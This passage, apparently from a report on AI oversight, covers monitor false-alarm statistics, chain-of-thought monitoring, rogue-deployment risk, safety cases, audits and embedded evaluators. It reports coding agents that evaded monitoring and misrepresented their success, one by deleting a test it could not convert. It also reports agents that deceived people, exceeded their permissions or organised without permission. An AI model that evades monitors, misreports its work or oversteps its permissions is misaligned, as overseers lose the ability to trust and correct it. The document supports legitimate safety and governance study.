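- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The reviewers therefore receive about 10,000 false alarms for 10 true ones. Only about 0.1% of alerts are serious, although the monitor classifies about 99.9% of the logs correctly. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem because this percentage depends so heavily on how common serious cases are in the logs.

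If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 104 people working eight hours a day. Each of them would see a true alarm roughly once every ten working days, so they would have good reason to expect the next alert to be false and could easily become careless. Halting a job at every alert would also stop thousands of harmless jobs, so an automatic stop is practical only for a much smaller group of high-priority alerts.

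Better detection would barely change the share of alerts that are real. If the monitor caught 99.9% of serious logs instead of 99%, it would find one more serious log about every 11 days. But reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would spare reviewers 9,000 alerts a day. For half of all alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in a million harmless logs.

A second monitor can help by rechecking the alerts. If it dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the true ones, people would receive about 100 false alerts and nine true ones, which a small team could handle. But the two monitors may make the same mistakes. If the second therefore dismissed only half of the false alerts, 5,000 would remain.

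A serious incident usually leaves many logs, which also helps reviewers. If 100 logs record parts of one attack and a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each, it has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. The real chance would be lower because the logs would resemble one another, so a monitor that missed one would be more likely to miss the rest. Grouping related alerts also saves time, because a harmless behavior that an agent repeats may set off thousands of them.

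How often models misbehave depends on what counts as misbehaviour. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) analysed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert.

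If 2% of 10 million daily logs contained such behaviour, there would be 200,000 cases a day. False alarms would then be a minor problem, but no company could have people read all the real cases. It would have to decide which kinds of misbehaviour people should review and which it should only count.

Nobody can calculate a monitor's sensitivity from its alerts alone, because the cases it missed are among the logs it didn't flag. OpenAI therefore sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag, which is about 500,000 logs a day in the example. According to Diario TI, Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic. This included traffic from the cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached real systems.

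### AI systems as monitors

Only AI systems can read logs on this scale, so the quality of oversight depends on how well one model can judge another. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment in which an agent worked on a software task while also attempting a different task. A second model reviewed the agent's actions and tried to detect the other task. Its accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models.

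A developer's newest model can be difficult to monitor because there may be no stronger model to do it. Anthropic uses weaker models as monitors. They are cheaper to run, and a developer has usually had longer to study them, but they may be unable to interpret a more capable agent's actions. A copy of the new model would be better at this, but it might share the flaws the developer is trying to detect.

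Apollo Research wants evaluators to check a monitor's trustworthiness separately from its ability. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes claims that a developer should be able to support with evidence. The first three are that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that the developer has good reason to trust them. A monitor that recognised misbehaviour but didn't report it could meet the first two conditions and fail the third.

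Outside investigators have shown that developers' monitors are fallible, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says these monitors have also caught many real instances of harmful behaviour.

### The case for reading the chain of thought

Chain-of-thought monitoring is unusually promising because it can reveal what an agent intends. If an action log records that an agent opened a file of passwords, for example, the chain of thought might show whether the agent was following a user's instructions or looking for a way out of its sandbox.

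The argument that models will continue to reveal their plans has two parts. First, a model may need to write its reasoning down to solve a hard problem. METR found that the most advanced models at four companies relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks. The models' design made long chains of reasoning impossible without ordinary language. Second, a model may be poor at controlling what it writes. OpenAI found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought when asked to, which suggests that they would also struggle to keep a plan out of them.

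A METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitors by playing a misbehaving agent, which unintentionally produced some evidence for monitoring an agent's written reasoning. METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. Unlike a person, who can keep such notes private, an agent that has to reason in writing leaves them where a monitor can read them.

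Training can destroy this advantage, because a model that is penalized for writing about a plan to cheat may learn only to stop writing about it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. Diario TI reports that Anthropic doesn't train its models against the monitor that looks for reward hacking in its training data. Both companies give up an obvious way to correct bad reasoning so that they can still detect it.

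METR's finding concerned models from early 2026. OpenAI has since reported that chain-of-thought monitoring weakened in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September. The method still has some use, but a developer can't assume that a new model's reasoning is as informative as the last one's. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. If a test showed a decline, the company would have to rely more on action logs, activations and containment, or restrict what the model could do.

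### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Most of the evidence on internal monitoring comes from the companies themselves. METR tried to assess this monitoring from outside in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought.

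METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity:

- **Means:** The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
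- **Motive:** When they faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity:** Monitoring of the agents' reasoning was likely to work, but the companies' systems varied in quality.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

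The July incident fits the first conclusion fairly well. OpenAI's agents organised themselves without permission and went unrecognised for weeks. For most of that time, nobody was conducting the kind of investigation METR had in mind. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

The companies could not veto the public report, but METR needed their approval to disclose non-public information about them. They could remove or anonymize details, and METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left.

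METR says it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its judgment. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Its conclusion about what agents could do is more reliable than this suggests, because METR could also draw on its own tests and on public incidents. The report is much less useful for judging which company has the worst monitoring.

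### Safety cases before training continues

Under monitoring, whoever wants to stop a training run usually has to show that something is wrong. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to proceed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to AI developers, saying that they should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

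On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a full safety case. In August, the company had kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

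A training team might claim that if an agent escapes its sandbox, staff will stop it before it harms anyone outside the company. The team would have to show that monitors cover the whole run and detect escapes quickly, that someone will answer the alert, and that the stop command works. Evidence against any of these would weaken the claim. If OpenAI had required such an argument in June, the alert its responders dismissed could have become a reason to reconsider the run.

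The proposed review has several steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report:

1. The training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for flaws and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team answers the criticism.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
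5. If a new problem undermines the argument, such as a security weakness, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The senior leader in charge of a run would be responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI would consider this in performance reviews. The dissenting report and company leaders' individual vetoes would give sceptics more influence than they would have in an ordinary meeting. Auditors would have enough access to check the safety case, but everyone who could approve or block the run would work for the company that wants the model.

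It is also hard to make a safety case in advance for a model that training will change. An aircraft manufacturer can test the design it wants to certify, whereas reinforcement learning may produce new abilities halfway through a run. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes a rigorous safety case harder for AI than for aviation. Reviewing the case during the run is sensible because each checkpoint provides new evidence, but reviewers still have to predict how further training will change the model.

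The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning and left out internal and external deployment. Raj reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), the commentator who had criticised OpenAI's July account doubted that the proposal would be enough but called it "miles ahead" of existing practice if the company fully implemented it. With so many jobs to approve, safety cases risk becoming forms that busy researchers copy from one job to the next.

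### What companies disclose about internal use

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published accounts, in varying detail, of how they monitor their own agents. OpenAI lists the kinds of work its monitors cover. According to Diario TI, Anthropic says most high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but gives no percentages.

The law requires less than these accounts contain. California's SB 53 calls only for periodic risk summaries, and the EU's Code of Practice calls only for a description of how a developer has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what information about internal deployment a company must disclose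 or make public.

Companies can interpret such duties narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with the Californian and European rules. Its risk process covers released models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, but the company can change those practices more easily than a legislature can change a law.

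Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that every developer should answer. They include:

- How much of the company's internal computing goes to these models?
- How long do agents work without human direction?
- What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review?
- Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors?
- Roughly how many employees have access?

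Developers could object that the answers would help competitors, or teach attackers and misaligned models how to avoid the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish only summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. They also suggest that developers update test scores after every major change to an internal model, and at least every 90 days.

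This is a reasonable compromise, but a regulator would also need figures for coverage, sensitivity and response time. Without these figures, a company that reviews every log within minutes and one that samples 0.2% of its logs weeks later could both truthfully report that they monitor internal use.

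## Independent audits and evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who could read the monitoring records would quickly tell those two companies apart. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose making such access routine through audits. The auditors would verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and judge whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company samples 0.2% of its logs, as it claims, and still conclude that this is too little.

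They want auditors to look at four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one component can lead to a wrong conclusion about the company. For example, an auditor might find that a monitor catches 95% of misbehaving agents in the transcripts she tests it on. That finding would have revealed little about OpenAI's safety in July, because the company wasn't running its misalignment monitors during the cybersecurity evaluations that went wrong.

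### Four levels of assurance

Some audits require much more trust than others. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that people who rely on an audit know how much confidence it deserves.

Suppose a developer gives an auditor a model and tells her it is the company's most capable. At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the best of current practice, she can test that model, read what the company provides and report on the model's properties, but she has to take the company's word that no stronger model exists. At AAL-2, she sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole organisation. She might compare the compute records with the list of training runs and ask why thousands of chips had no listed work in a particular month. If the records and her interviews support the claim, she can say it is probably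 true, although the company made the records.

At AAL-3, she would assume even less and examine all relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, she could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. In this example, she would have to establish that the company has no hidden cluster and has not falsified the records of a declared one.

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. To rule out deception, an auditor needs evidence that the company can't fake, and methods for checking a training record independently, such as recomputing a sample of the work, still need years of development. The audit also requires a team with expertise in AI evaluation, security and corporate governance, and few such teams exist. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to pilot the higher levels. Until those work, they recommend AAL-1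 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. If a company announces that it has passed an audit but doesn't give the level, its customers can't tell whether the auditor checked the company's statements or relied on them.

A good audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. For example, a finding that agents cannot reach the internet would lapse when engineers changed the network settings. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, and use automated checks for software that changes daily.

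Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and the research organisation Transluce, which all assess AI companies. That gives readers reason to be cautious about the contributors' view of how much auditing the world needs, but not to doubt their admission that half of their scale is not currently achievable.

### Seven questions about working inside a company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access close to that of its employees. This could give an auditor much of what she needs for AAL-2. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. GovAI breaks the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions:

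| Question | Options | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; the models' alignment | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | For a fixed period, for a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
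| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern the work? | Terms on access, security, independence and legal protection | Both sides agree on all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary or the details | The details, at least every quarter |
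| Where do serious concerns go? | Nowhere in particular, to a senior employee, to an oversight body such as the board or to a government | To a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body; eventually to a government if these fail |

How long evaluators stay matters most when they find a problem. If an evaluator on a three-week review discovers that agents can obtain an administrator's password, she may be gone before the company announces a fix. If she works there continuously, she can try the attack again the next month to check that the fix works. She also has less need for unannounced visits, because it is harder for a company to hide problems from someone who is there every working day.

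GovAI recommends giving evaluators any information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. A list of permitted documents and people would demand less of the developer, but it works only if someone knew beforehand which ones would matter. An evaluator using such a list to investigate the Hugging Face incident might never have asked about the messages that one OpenAI team saw in May.

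None of the seven answers gives evaluators the power to stop a training run. Evaluators can warn people inside the company, and GovAI's proposal would require the developer to publish which of their recommendations it will adopt. They are most likely to prevent harm by finding a weakness before any agent uses it.

Developers worry about their secrets because evaluators who work on site will see things unrelated to the assessment. Developers may also fear that evaluators will uncover wrongdoing and that a court will order it disclosed. GovAI suggests supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor.

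On-site work can also be safer than sending sensitive material to the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up substantial credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but an evaluator that stored several developers' secrets would be a more tempting target.

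### From one evaluator to several teams

In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors in the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. METR (2026) reports that he found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. He also gave Anthropic examples of covert attacks to help improve its monitors. Anthropic received his full 26-page report, and only some METR staff received a redacted version, so the public cannot check METR's judgement of how serious the weaknesses were.

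The second assessment was the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI in July and August. The investigators couldn't query the research model or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about 146 eight-hour days to read at one a minute. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which GovAI describes as often unreliable.

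On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that also calls for outside assessors.

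Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give this access to a team from METR. Six METR employees now have company laptops and office space at Anthropic. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, each of which has its own task, as ITPro and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) describe:

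- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to undermine the training and safeguards meant to control them.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training to help fix unwanted behaviour.
- **METR** will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and separately check whether OpenAI's monitoring would recognise it. Both assessments concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
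- **Transluce** will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are adequate. In 2027, it plans to study how the company uses the results when deciding on a release.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing. Goodfire will publish findings, but mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. METR has the most freedom, at least in its first assessment, where it can decide what to investigate and how. The scope of its second assessment was still under discussion when OpenAI announced the programme.

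### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe the terms of METR's access at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Infobae's account of the same agreement give the fullest description of the terms at OpenAI.

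| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms, mainly for Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices; no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Attempts by models to undermine control, in agreed models and periods; OpenAI can withhold information for security, commercial or technical reasons |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months |
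| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement for substantive talks with anyone whom the company has not approved |
| Internal messages | METR can use internal tools roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams do | No access to Slack, according to a critic of the programme |
| Publication | METR publishes without Anthropic's approval | Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain the limits of its work |
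| Redaction | Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information; METR can dispute this publicly without revealing what is missing | OpenAI can limit which supporting evidence Apollo publishes |

The comparison makes Anthropic look slightly better than it should, because METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and not need permission. A Reuters report carried by NDTV adds that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

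Critics accuse OpenAI of breaking Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the assessors' access is very narrow and only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She argues that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots, and that nobody would call someone an employee if they had no Slack and could discuss the company only with approved colleagues. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

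OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and says it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get an official statement about something they learned informally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

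Under these terms, the critics are right that the assessors do not have employee-like access. The lack of standards is a reason to start with a pilot, but Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier despite it. Access to Slack would be especially useful for finding out why staff ignored a warning, because an assessor could read what they wrote at the time instead of asking them to remember it.

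However, Apollo has deep access within its narrow subject. Its six evaluators can examine code, training data, training records and intermediate versions of the models, which they couldn't do by testing only the final checkpoint. They want to know whether training rewards models for undermining control, and these materials are probably more useful for this than the company's messages. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, although Apollo may find it hard to tell whether a document it hasn't seen was withheld for that reason or because it is commercially sensitive.

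### METR's report on research at Anthropic

METR had meanwhile been studying how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to find and fix problems in each new model, and could eventually let AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement. Anthropic had arranged the study before the September pledges. The terms were stricter than those METR got in October, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November.

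METR worked on its report for 11 weeks. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, and Anthropic's spending on its own AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff members, but not on particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide information it considered too sensitive.

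The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement was less precise than the statistical interval. It thought that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3. The interval covers uncertainty in the growth of the index, not the possibility that the index measures progress poorly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's reasons for caution: the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

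The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI (on a simple reading, about 0.7 of the extra 0.9), with a lot of uncertainty. Staff attributed much more to AI, and in informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a faster researcher may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

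Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR had access to newer models that the company had not released, and including them raised the estimate to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October.

### What the redactions leave

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller defence by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive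 and could serve as a roadmap for other companies, which would make the danger worse.

If METR is right that faster research increases the risk, publishing how to speed it up could do harm. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and readers can't tell which ones were necessary for safety. The company was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to care how the report affected investors, though it isn't obvious whether they would find rapid self-improvement attractive or alarming.

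The report is still of some use, because METR examined internal data over several weeks rather than merely repeating Anthropic's conclusions, and McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. A mistake in reading the test scores is therefore unlikely to explain the whole acceleration. The share due to AI deserves less confidence, because METR calls it uncertain and readers cannot repeat the analysis. METR's statement that it saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months calls for the most caution. METR says that it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

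METR's most useful finding for oversight may be that Anthropic's public risk report was less informative than the private version. In August, the public report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that number, but few readers would have guessed from it that the number was so close to two.

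In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator with only the public report could not have compared it with the actual acceleration, and the redactions did not prevent METR from publishing its conclusion.

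METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder to accept an expert's summary in place of the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, had raised this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make safety claims in a form that someone could clearly confirm or refute.

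Financial auditors can keep a company's accounts confidential and still give a useful opinion, because they judge the accounts by standards that others know. An evaluator of loss-of-control risk may have to invent the method during the assessment, and if the evidence is also secret, other researchers can't point out errors in it. Cotra's objection applies less to simpler claims, such as that monitors were running on every training job. An auditor needs expertise and access to report this, but doesn't have to invent a method.

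### Who pays, who grants access and who chooses

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting the financial part. It is funded by donations and, according to METR's *Featured Research*, does not accept payment for risk assessments. But it does accept free access and tokens from AI companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It also needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, so a developer that disliked its findings could block the next evaluation by refusing access.

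So far, METR's criticism of Anthropic has not ended their relationship. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access later in the year. This is encouraging, but good relations can also influence an evaluator in ways that never become public. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report* that it had left out some unflattering claims.

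Apollo Research has a different potential conflict. It will now judge whether OpenAI can detect attempts by models to undermine control. It has already worked on this problem with OpenAI, testing methods to prevent scheming, and it offers its own monitoring product for it, called Watcher. This experience is also one reason to choose Apollo.

How auditors are chosen may matter more than how they are paid. The companies choose their evaluators, and a developer that could choose after seeing the results would have a great advantage. Suppose five honest auditors each have an independent 30% chance of approving a weak safety case. A company that must use a particular one has a 30% chance of approval, but a company that can approach all five and publish only the most favorable result has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

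Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for mandatory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and new ways to pay for audits. They would create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants who audit American listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so a lenient auditor would risk losing all its clients as well as its reputation.

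### What six people can check

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. He says that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. The comparison also fails because a bank examiner works for a public authority and does not depend on the bank's invitation.

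Six people can still learn a lot by sampling. Suppose a company's staff handled 2,000 alerts in a month and wrongly dismissed 5% of them. A random sample of 60 alerts would have a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake, so a small team could discover that the company was careless. But if staff made only one mistake, even one as serious as OpenAI's on 27 June, the same sample would have a 3% chance of including it. Evaluators have to know where to look to find rare mistakes, which is why conversations with staff are so valuable.

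The shortage of evaluators also makes the system less independent than one would expect from the number of agreements. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare their practices, but any weakness in its methods will affect both assessments. GovAI recommends involving several organisations when one alone lacks the necessary expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia, and warn that auditing could become box-ticking if it grows faster than the supply of competent people.

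### Audit duties in law

Both companies' arrangements last only as long as the companies consent to them. A legal duty to undergo an audit would remove that choice, but how much the audit could find would depend on the details of that duty.

Illinois's SB 315 imposes the most direct duty. As GovAI quotes it, large frontier developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the bill's section on safety frameworks. That section requires developers to publish, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and test safeguards. A compliance audit can establish whether a company has met these requirements without establishing whether its safety practices are good enough. The developer also hires its own auditor, and a year is a long gap between audits when METR estimates that Anthropic just made two years of progress in one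 year.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have adequately qualified independent evaluators test their models. It does not require an audit of the whole company, so a developer could comply without showing the evaluators how staff respond to alerts.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 address the auditors instead. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers that obtained certification some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would have required frontier developers to undergo audits. Both could help the public identify qualified auditors, but SB 813 would also have made a lenient certificate more consequential, because a developer could have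 used it in court.

Governments can also create demand for audits when they buy AI systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public bodies require audits from AI suppliers, especially in health and defence, and that insurers help pay for research into which auditors do good work.

A law could also specify who sees the evidence that a company withholds from the public. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report while the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full version. Mowshowitz urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Either approach would let officials or legislators examine the evidence for the acceleration without showing Anthropic's competitors how to achieve it, provided they could keep the evidence secret and had staff who could understand it.

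## Supervising models after release, and models that cannot be recalled

Tests and audits mostly examine a model before the public uses it. After release, the provider (the company that runs the model for customers, usually its developer) can keep supervising it, because every request passes through the provider's servers. The provider can block an answer, suspend a customer or withdraw the model, but it loses most of these powers if it publishes the weights or someone steals them.

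### What a provider can do on its own servers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier also checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. If it does, a slower model classifies the type of danger the answer poses and blocks answers in the most serious categories. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's activations while Astra generates an answer, and can pause the answer while a separate system checks it for harm.

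Refusals alone would not be enough. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of those about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, a user who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. The classifiers should catch some of these successes, and ten attempts are also a reason to review the user's account.

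OpenAI can monitor a suspicious account more closely, restrict what it can do, suspend it, or ban it. It also trained Astra with a second, stricter set of refusals, which it can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

A provider often learns little from a single request, because attackers and honest security testers ask for many of the same things. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of a tester's requests and 3% of an attacker's. After 1,000 requests, the tester would have about 10 flags and the attacker about 30. A provider that suspended accounts at 20 flags would stop about 98% of such attackers and wrongly suspend about 0.3% of such testers. But if the attacker spread the 1,000 requests over 50 accounts, each account would average only 0.6 flags. The provider would then have to work out which accounts belonged together, for example from payment details or the timing of requests.

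### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

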